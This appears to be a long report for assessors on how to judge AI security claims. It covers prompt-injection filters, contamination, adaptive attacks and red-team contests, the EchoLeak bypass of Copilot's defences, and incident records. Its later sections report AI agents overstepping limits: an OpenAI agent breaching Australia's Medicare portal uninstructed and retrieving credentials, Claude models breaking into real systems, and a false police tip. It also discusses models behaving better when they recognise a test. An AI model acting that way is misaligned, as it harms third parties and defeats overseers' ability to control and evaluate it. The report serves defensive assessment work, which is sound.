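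The choice of attacks matters just as much. When Palit and Woods included the application's instructions, Lakera Guard caught every attack generated by Garak, a widely used testing tool, but missed 83% of those from another tool, PromptMap. A vendor could run only Garak and truthfully advertise a 100% detection rate. The tests used few prompts, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

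Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* calls the company's filter "a strong defense against prompt injection attacks". Palit and Woods found that it caught between 36% and 48% of attacks, depending on the test. The two statements are hard to compare because "strong" doesn't specify a detection rate. Microsoft may also have improved the product since the tests.

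Accuracy can also mislead. In Palit and Woods's main test, about 76% of the prompts were malicious, so a filter that blocked every message would have had an accuracy of about 76%. Lakera Guard's was 60.8%. ChatGPT-3.5, which they used for comparison, was more accurate than every dedicated filter, at 84.8%, but it flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. An assessor should therefore ask for the detection and false alarm rates separately, and ignore accuracy unless the mix of messages in the test resembles real use.

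Some filters do well in independent tests. PIGuard, another dedicated detector, caught 92.1% of prompt injections in Waibl and colleagues' test and flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts. None of the researchers works for a filter vendor, so this is better evidence than a similar figure on a product page. It is still weak evidence of how PIGuard would perform against determined attackers, because the benchmark leaves out attacks that adapt to the filter, long conversations and agents.

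### When the test resembles the training data

A benchmark overstates security if the developer has trained the system on the same attacks, a problem known as contamination. Palit and Woods suspect this of the Deepset collection because the filters were more accurate on it, though they add that its attacks may be easier. Their evidence is weak because most Deepset prompts are harmless, which raises the accuracy of any filter that rarely gives false alarms. For example, the accuracy of Microsoft's filter rose from 50% to 77% on Deepset, but the share of attacks it caught rose only from 36% to 39%.

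Waibl and colleagues later reported that Lakera Guard caught an average of 95.6% of prompt injection attacks across two public collections, one of them Deepset's. To reach that average, the filter must have caught at least 91% of the Deepset attacks, compared with 71% in the earlier study. An outsider can't tell whether Lakera improved the filter, the settings differed, or the training data included public attacks.

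A system can score higher on a test if it trained on data from the same source, even if it never trained on the test items themselves. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and measured the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. For detectors based on one Llama model, this chance was 99.6% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 91.2% when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

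The likely reason is that many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. One harmless dataset consists of emails from the energy company Enron, so a detector can do well by learning that anything formatted like an Enron email is safe. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin works for a security vendor, Zenity, but the result casts doubt on vendors' usual evidence, so it's hard to see a bias in the company's favour. The result also means that Lakera's promise never to train on PINT inputs, though valuable, may not be enough if Lakera trains on other attacks from the same sources.

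Waibl and colleagues found a subtler version of this in their own benchmark. A small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the rest. The researchers had used a modified Mistral model to write some of the test prompts, and they suspected that the small model was detecting the modified model's style. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

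Vendors know about these problems. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* states that developers have fitted their products so closely to public prompt injection benchmarks that the scores are no longer informative, and that scoring 99% on such a benchmark doesn't mean a product is effective. Lakera was promoting its own benchmark, but Fomin's results support the point.

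### NIST's hidden test data

One solution is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme. Data providers submit a private dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. NIST publishes the scores with a measure of their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

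NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists first tasks involving quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics data and video events. These tasks measure performance, not resistance to attack, so a vendor who cites an AITE score as evidence of security is misleading buyers. NIST also warns that the results may not carry over to new data and tasks and are not endorsements.

Hidden data could still be useful for security if someone submits a suitable task, such as a private collection of prompt injections. Developers couldn't train on it, and every product would face the same attacks. But repeated use can make scores on a fixed test less reliable, even when the data are hidden. A vendor that submits 50 versions of a filter and keeps the best-scoring one has partly fitted the filter to the hidden data without seeing them. NIST could reduce this problem by limiting the number of submissions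 or replacing the data regularly.

Secrecy also doesn't help if the model can tell that it's being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Benchmark scenarios can look artificial, and a model that recognises one may behave more carefully than it would with a real user. If a model recognises 40% of the scenarios and resists every attack in those, a measured attack success rate of 10% means a rate of about 17% in the scenarios it doesn't recognise. Waibl and colleagues report exploratory signs that leading models pick up traces of their own authorship in text, which could make evaluation awareness harder to measure. Testers can reduce the risk by basing scenarios on real documents and by searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, although a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

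### NIST's advice on evaluation

In its guidance AI 100-2, NIST describes results from different papers as "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. It calls for standard benchmarks, and for researchers to measure a defence's drawbacks as well as its security. One defence may stop more attacks while another makes fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs, and a single score hides that trade-off.

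NIST also says that a defence has to work against unforeseen attacks, so the people who propose it should try to break it themselves. It acknowledges that this is difficult and takes time, and that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries a different type of attack. Developers also have a reason to stop early when they attack their own product. A regulator can ask for a record of the attempts, including who made them, what they knew about the defence and how many hours they spent.

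## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

Determined attackers study a defence before choosing an attack, and a fixed test leaves this step out. Cryptographers have assumed such an attacker since at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak because staff change jobs and enemies capture equipment, and replacing a design can take years, while changing a key takes minutes.

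Most AI defences have no secret key, and every customer of a prompt filter gets roughly the same filter, so an attacker can buy a subscription and practise in private. Once someone finds an attack that works, others can copy it without any skill. Researchers therefore judge a defence by how well it withstands the strongest attacker who knows its design, and give little weight to a good average against many weak attackers.

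### How researchers broke the image defences

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting altered images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them hid the information that standard attacks use to find harmful alterations, but such alterations still existed. The researchers adapted their attacks and broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partially.

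In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the defences they examined. This result should worry regulators because the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on those defences themselves. A developer can therefore honestly report that a defence survived adaptive attacks and still be wrong about its security.

Carlini took part in all three studies and in the main study of language models described below. Much of the evidence about which defences fail comes from a fairly small group, and some defences may look secure only because nobody in that group has examined them.

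### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*, most developers of defences for language models were testing them on stored prompts, or with generic attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues considered this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. They took 12 published defences and attacked each with methods from four families:

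- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when it succeeds.
- Search methods have a language model propose many variations and keep the most promising.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers used only the attack families they thought most likely to work, as a real attacker would. The rates below are shares of attacked test cases, not of attempts.

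| Type of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
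| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. MetaSecAlign's rate on the AgentDojo benchmark was originally 2%, but the new attack raised it to 96%. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's stored attacks, did no better against the new attack. PIGuard, which did well in Waibl and colleagues' fixed test, was also the hardest filter to beat here, but an attacker who adapted still succeeded in most cases.

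Of the 12 defences, MELON is the most like a cipher with a key, because it relies on a hidden prompt. Keeping its whole design secret lowered the attack success rate only from 95% to 76%. A vendor who refuses to explain a defence "for security reasons" may therefore be gaining little security from the secrecy.

As a group, people did better than automated search. The contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared the two, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively 100%. But hundreds of people competed against one program, and a typical contestant may well have done worse than the program. Two of the researchers come from HackAPrompt, which runs contests of this kind, so they have some interest in showing that contests work.

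Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the figures across defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so RPO's 98% is for requests for harmful information, while MetaSecAlign's 96% is for agents with tools. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and the program that attacked the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which many products don't show to outsiders. The 12 defences aren't a random sample of what companies sell, and only Google's Model Armor is proprietary. Several of the researchers work for Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious reason to make Model Armor look weak.

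The original claims still don't hold. Researchers had published these defences as protection against attack and reported attack success rates near zero, but the rates did not stay near zero when attackers adapted to the defences. The study is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary criminals would succeed against a company that uses one of these defences as one layer of its security. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

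### Government tests of AI agents

Government institutes have found similar gaps in commercial models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a study from January 2025, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The study used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting the benchmark's own attacks.

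Staff from the American institute and its British counterpart developed new attacks specifically for this model. They used a random sample of tasks in a simulated office, then tried the attacks on other tasks they had set aside, so success there couldn't come from tuning an attack to the exact task. The best existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the best new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems, so an attacker might not need to know much about where a company uses its agent.

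The institute also measured the effect of repeating the same attack. Across five malicious goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every goal had the same 57% chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80%, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time. An attacker who repeats a failed attack is therefore much less dangerous than one who revises it, and testers should report whether they repeated or revised their attacks.

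The average success rate also hid large differences in how much harm the attacks could do. Running a malicious program was one of the goals with a high success rate, and it could give an attacker control of the user's computer. CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal separately. Otherwise, a vendor could improve its average by blocking attacks that only send harmless emails.

Some government testing covers whole products. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of a statement by OpenAI. A test of the model alone might have missed these flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

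### A contest against 13 models

Both institutes later worked on a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a share of $40,000, making about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of this. In one scenario, attackers had to make an email-sorting assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

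Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their attacks worked in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look much worse when counted by scenario, since at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks made in a single step, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess at both. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and an expert's rate would be higher. Successes also accumulated at a roughly constant pace until the end, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

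Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, and Anthropic's models performed best. This conflict of interest probably had little effect on the ranking. Participants saw only anonymous model names, and in 39 of the 41 scenarios that the organisers designed, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

After the contest, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model in the contest, with success rates between 44% and 81%, while those that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern. Attacks developed against a strong model therefore give assessors a good starting point for testing a weaker one. A vendor's test is easier to pass if it reuses attacks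 from a test of a weak model.

### Whether newer models resist better

The best models have improved against stored attacks. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker has a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models improved less, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

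On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan published newer results, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. Nvidia helped to develop many of the tracker's tests but came last on this test, which is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favour its partners.

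These figures don't come from attackers who studied the model. The benchmark behind the Opus 5 result is a collection of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), so it is closer to a fixed test. Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive team of AI agents broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios with up to 320 attempts. The scenarios differed too, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap between 2.3% and 34%, but a buyer who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate a patient attacker.

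A similar gap appeared in August 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that Anthropic hired an outside firm to test an automatic safety check that had just become the default. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and measured an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed an attack for this product and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of tries. The exact rate is uncertain because Rehberger made only a few tries, but the firm's 720 runs clearly hadn't covered that attack.

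Attack success rates for the same model can also vary with the environment the agent works in. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model was operating a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Publishing all of these numbers is good practice, and few developers do.

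Jailbreaks show much the same trend. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and found that simple disguises, which once worked well, now almost always fail. The best adaptive search still got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests, or about 900. Cisco tested 15 models and found that attackers usually did much better over a conversation than with a single message. For GPT-5.4 the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Cisco sells protection that works outside the model and concluded that customers need it, but it also reported that single messages worked better against three Amazon models.

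Resistance to hijacking has improved, probably by a lot for the leading closed models. In early 2025, a few government staff hijacked a leading model in 81% of test cases. By late 2026, a large team of AI agents had a 34% success rate against the best one, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. But in every adaptive test so far, attacks have succeeded more often than a bank would accept if the model were its only defence.

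### Whether real attackers are this strong

Some researchers think these tests assume an attacker who doesn't exist. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that the field has been too lenient with attacks and too strict with defences. Since Athalye and colleagues' paper, reviewers have expected a defence to survive an attacker who can send the model unlimited queries and faces no other protections. Real systems also have passwords, logs and staff who notice strange behaviour. Researchers have responded to reviewers' expectations by trying to build perfect models. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox either filter the model's inputs or change the model.

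One published attack targets a hospital system that detects staff snooping in patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who hides an improper record request among a series of harmless-looking ones. If the attacker knows exactly how the detector works and can see every access log, the attack always escapes detection. If the attacker can see only part of the logs, the success rate falls to 25%. Even that version assumes knowledge of roughly 25,000 requests a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. To get the rest, an attacker would probably need help from someone in the IT department, who could bypass the detector anyway.

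Eykholt and colleagues also point out that many evasion attacks need thousands of unusual queries, which a defender can notice and block. This is a good reason not to treat every published attack as an urgent threat. For example, a regulator who required a hospital's detector to withstand unlimited queries from a nurse would waste the hospital's money.

The argument is less persuasive for prompt injection. Someone who hides instructions in a CV or a web page doesn't need access to the company's system, because the system will read the text in normal use. The attacker can practise on a similar product, and the contest results suggest that many of the attacks will also work on the company's system. Monitoring helps, but a vendor who relies on it should let testers try to evade it, as with any other defence.

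Evidence from the open internet gives the sceptics some support. Google's security staff searched a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, looking for hidden instructions to AI systems. According to the Japanese technology site @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026), they found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests to leave the site alone. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and the sophisticated attacks described in recent research did not appear in significant numbers. However, malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more sophisticated as AI makes them cheaper. The search covered only public web pages, where an attacker targeting a specific victim would have little reason to plant instructions.

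### The falling price of a skilled attacker

The sceptics' case depends on skilled attackers being rare and expensive. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published evidence that they are becoming cheap. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

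A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were given only a goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, as a skilled human does when adapting to an unfamiliar defence.

The test has important limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. Zero Energy is also an ordinary computer network, so the result doesn't directly measure how well AI can attack AI. Kurakin and colleagues' experiment does measure this directly, and in it the stronger attacking model succeeded where three weaker ones had failed. In February 2026 AISI (the UK institute) also announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks for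 the best-defended systems.

Safeguards on public models will stop some people from using them this way. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with similar hacking abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security, and users can remove the safeguards from those. If a security standard takes three years to write, its drafters should assume that an attacker with a few hundred dollars will be able to run automated attacks nearly as strong as today's best.

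Both sides of this dispute could accept a compromise in which testers always know how the defence works, but their access and budget depend on the product. Details of a defence are hard to keep secret, and little is lost by sharing them with testers. A nurse doesn't get the detector's source code, but a stranger who emails an AI agent may be able to send a thousand emails. The vendor has to state these limits in the claim, and an assessor should ask how soon the budget will look too small.

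### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack proves only that these attackers didn't find a weakness with the time and tools they had. How much a failure should reassure an assessor depends on how likely the attackers were to succeed if there was something to find. Let $w$ be the assessor's initial estimate of the chance that the product has a serious weakness, and $q$ the chance that the testers would find it. If they find nothing, the chance that the weakness exists becomes

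$$\frac{w(1-q)}{w(1-q) + (1-w)}$$

Suppose $w$ is 80%, which seems fair given the history of these defences. If a team with a 10% chance of finding the weakness, if there is one, fails to find it, the estimate falls only to 78%. It falls to 67% if the team had a 50% chance, and to 29% if the team had a 90% chance. A clean report from a weak team, however long, is therefore almost no evidence that the defence is secure.

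An assessor can roughly estimate $q$ by having the same team attack a comparable system with known weaknesses. The research group FAR.AI did something similar in July 2026, when it ran 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques against each of four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 for Grok 4.5, where finding one cost about $58, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where finding one cost about $278. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Because the same search found many jailbreaks for two models, its failure on the others is evidence that they are harder to jailbreak with these techniques.

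It still doesn't show that those two models are secure. OpenAI reports that in its own jailbreak tests for hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's, because FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests, and OpenAI seems to have tested the model without its other safeguards. But OpenAI knew far more about its model than FAR.AI did, and its tests found much more.

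### What to ask about the testers

An assessor needs to know who the testers were. In Gray Swan's contest, a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. One person produced a family of attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models would have looked more secure. A list of the systems that a red team's members have broken before is therefore more informative than the number of experts on the team.

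How long testers keep trying matters almost as much. For several models in the contest, successes came noticeably faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and started to reuse it. A test that ended after 3,000 attempts would have missed this. Automated testers are similarly limited by computing power, and AISI found that raising those limits changes how capable an AI agent appears. The test report should state the hours, the number of attempts, the computing budget, and whether the testers were still finding new attacks when they stopped.

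Even a large number of successful attacks can lack variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that thousands of recorded attacks may be the same one repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack. An assessor should ask how many different weaknesses the testers found, and whether the vendor fixed them or only blocked the wording used in the attacks.

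To judge how much access the testers had, the assessor should find out whether they knew the design, could see the filter's scores or the model's reasoning, and attacked the product that customers use. Whether the vendor's contract lets the testers publish their findings is a separate problem.

A testing firm that gets the same fee whatever it finds, and hopes the vendor will hire it again, has little reason to spend an extra week on a difficult attack. Prizes can give testers a reason to keep trying. A contest in spring 2025 offered $171,800, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Nearly 2,000 people took part and broke every agent at least once, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. But the scoring rules also affect what contestants try. Nasr and colleagues' contest gave higher scores for shorter attacks, so some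 participants will have spent their time shortening an attack that already worked instead of looking for a new one. An assessor should therefore ask what the testers would have earned for one more successful attack.

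## Incident records, vulnerability reports and surveys of practitioners

A product in use can face attackers for years after a test ends, including some with ideas that no tester had. The record of these attacks can therefore show how a defence fares in practice, but it includes only those that somebody noticed and reported.

### What a quiet record can mean

Suppose a product faces $a$ attempted attacks in a year. A share $s$ of them succeed, someone notices a share $d$ of the successes, and a share $r$ of those become public. The expected number of public incidents is

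$$a \times s \times d \times r$$

Suppose two products each face 10,000 attempted attacks in a year. Against the first, 1% succeed, or 100 attacks. Its maker notices two of them, and one becomes public. Against the second, only 0.02% succeed, or two attacks. Its maker notices both, and one becomes public. Each product has one public incident, although attacks on the first succeed 50 times as often. A third product with very few customers might have no incidents because nobody tried to attack it.

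A vendor who says "no customer has ever reported a successful attack" has given only the result of this multiplication. An assessor can learn more by asking about $d$, which the vendor can measure by staging attacks on the live product without warning the staff who monitor it, then counting how many they notice. If they notice 2 out of 20, an empty incident log is very weak evidence of security.

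### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is a well-documented flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Microsoft already had a defence in place, but an outsider could send an employee one crafted email, and Copilot could then leak private data to the sender without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind. Copilot had a classifier to detect prompt injection and a second measure that removed suspicious links, as Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak*. The attack combined several bypasses to get past both.

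Aim Labs found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything.

One successful attack can't show how often the classifier fails, because the classifier may have stopped thousands of cruder emails. But EchoLeak does show why a vendor shouldn't multiply the failure rates of its layers. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get through all three. An attacker can instead study each layer and build a single message to pass them all, as Aim Labs did. Layers still help, because they make the attacker's job harder.

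Microsoft could also have foreseen the general problem. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen other products. The attack works when a model reads an attacker's text, has access to private data and has some way to send that data out. An assessor who knew this history could have asked what would stop Copilot from leaking data if the classifier missed an email.

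Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This is some evidence, because Microsoft runs the service and has better records than its customers. Its strength depends on whether Microsoft could use its logs to tell a theft from an employee's ordinary question to Copilot, and on how far back the logs go.

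The AI Incident Database's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) notes that Aim Labs belongs to a company that sells AI security tools. Aim Labs therefore has a reason to promote its discovery as a world first, but this is no reason to doubt the flaw itself, which Microsoft confirmed and fixed.

Between January and May, Microsoft knew about a critical flaw that its customers had no way of knowing about. Vendors normally withhold a flaw until it is fixed, because publishing it earlier helps attackers. A system with a clean public record can therefore have serious undisclosed flaws, so a regulator that can demand documents should ask the vendor for unresolved vulnerability reports.

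### What vulnerability databases and bug bounties leave out

EchoLeak has an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a shared identifier. For ordinary software, the entry lists the affected versions, so a company can check whether it runs one of them. The EchoLeak record in GCVE, a public vulnerability catalogue, lists Microsoft and the product, Copilot, but has only a dash for the version. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers can't choose which version they use or keep the old one to test the fix.

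A severity score rates how bad a flaw could be. It does not show how many customers an attacker reached, how long the flaw existed, or which defence failed.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where experts explained why flaws in AI models fit poorly into the vulnerability reporting system. There may be no patch to record, because flaws learned in training are hard to remove. A flaw may also disappear when the developer next updates the model, or exist only in a copy customised for one client. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, wearing sunglasses may defeat a facial recognition system, but few people would call that an attack.

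Counting CVE entries is a bad way to compare vendors. A company that invites researchers to test its systems and registers every flaw may have 20 entries, while a competitor that treats prompt injection as "expected model behaviour" has none.

Two broader incident databases don't measure how often anyone attacks AI systems, because both include harms such as deepfake fraud, in which the AI system works as the criminal intends. Their totals also differ because they collect and count differently. In August 2025 the AI Incident Database, a research project, held 1,140 publicly disclosed incidents, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 reports a month, enough to pass 1,140 in under four months. In April 2025 MITRE, an American non-profit, opened a site where companies can report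 attacks confidentially. This may bring in cases that companies would never publish, but outsiders can't inspect them.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Its records show which reports the company accepted and what it paid for them. They usually leave out failed attempts and the hours people spent, which an assessor would need to judge how likely the participants were to find a weakness. If the bounty excludes prompt injection, the absence of payments for it is not evidence that the system resists it. A vendor that cites its bounty as evidence should publish the scope, the rewards offered and the number of people who took part.

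### When a developer's own agent breaks in

Several of the best-documented incidents of 2026 weren't attacks on AI systems by outsiders. In June, an OpenAI agent looking up government spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although nobody had instructed it to.

The incident practices that NIST issued with the NSA and CISA in October class this as a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. According to the National Law Review, actions caused by a prompt injection fall outside the definition because the attacker's request counts as an instruction. The categories can still overlap. OpenAI failed to control its own agent in the Medicare breach, but for Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, the same event was an intrusion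 from outside.

A list of control incidents therefore does not show how well a model resists attackers. It is better evidence about monitoring, because it shows how long a developer took to notice that an agent had done something wrong and to tell the people affected.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent gained access early on 19 June. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after searching the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It notified Services Australia at least 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The public learned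 of the breach on 24 September.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, but a brief warning in August would have let the agency fix the vulnerability while OpenAI investigated. The agency's monitoring had also missed the breach, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's inquiry would ask why.

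Three Anthropic disclosures allow a rough comparison:

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Made public | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 83 days |
| Claude models break into real systems during tests (earliest case) | April | From 23 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
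| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 does the same | January | After the July disclosure | September | About 8 months |

Most of the delay in the Anthropic cases came before the company noticed anything. It then published within about a week in July and 11 days in October. The Philadelphia police, who received the false tip, still called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The tip did no harm because the police's system had marked it as spam, but nobody in the department knew that an AI model had written it.

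The break-ins happened during hacking exercises that should have had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected. Anthropic says its models were also running without the monitoring it normally adds to released products. The OpenAI agent lacked the usual safeguards too. The delays are therefore a poor estimate of how long either company would take to notice an attack on a customer's product, but they do show that neither was watching its riskiest experiments closely enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

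### Why early accounts and recent counts mislead

The first account of an incident may be wrong. In its September email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By 28 September, when it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI had changed its account. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model had retrieved credentials and internal files and had run commands on the server.

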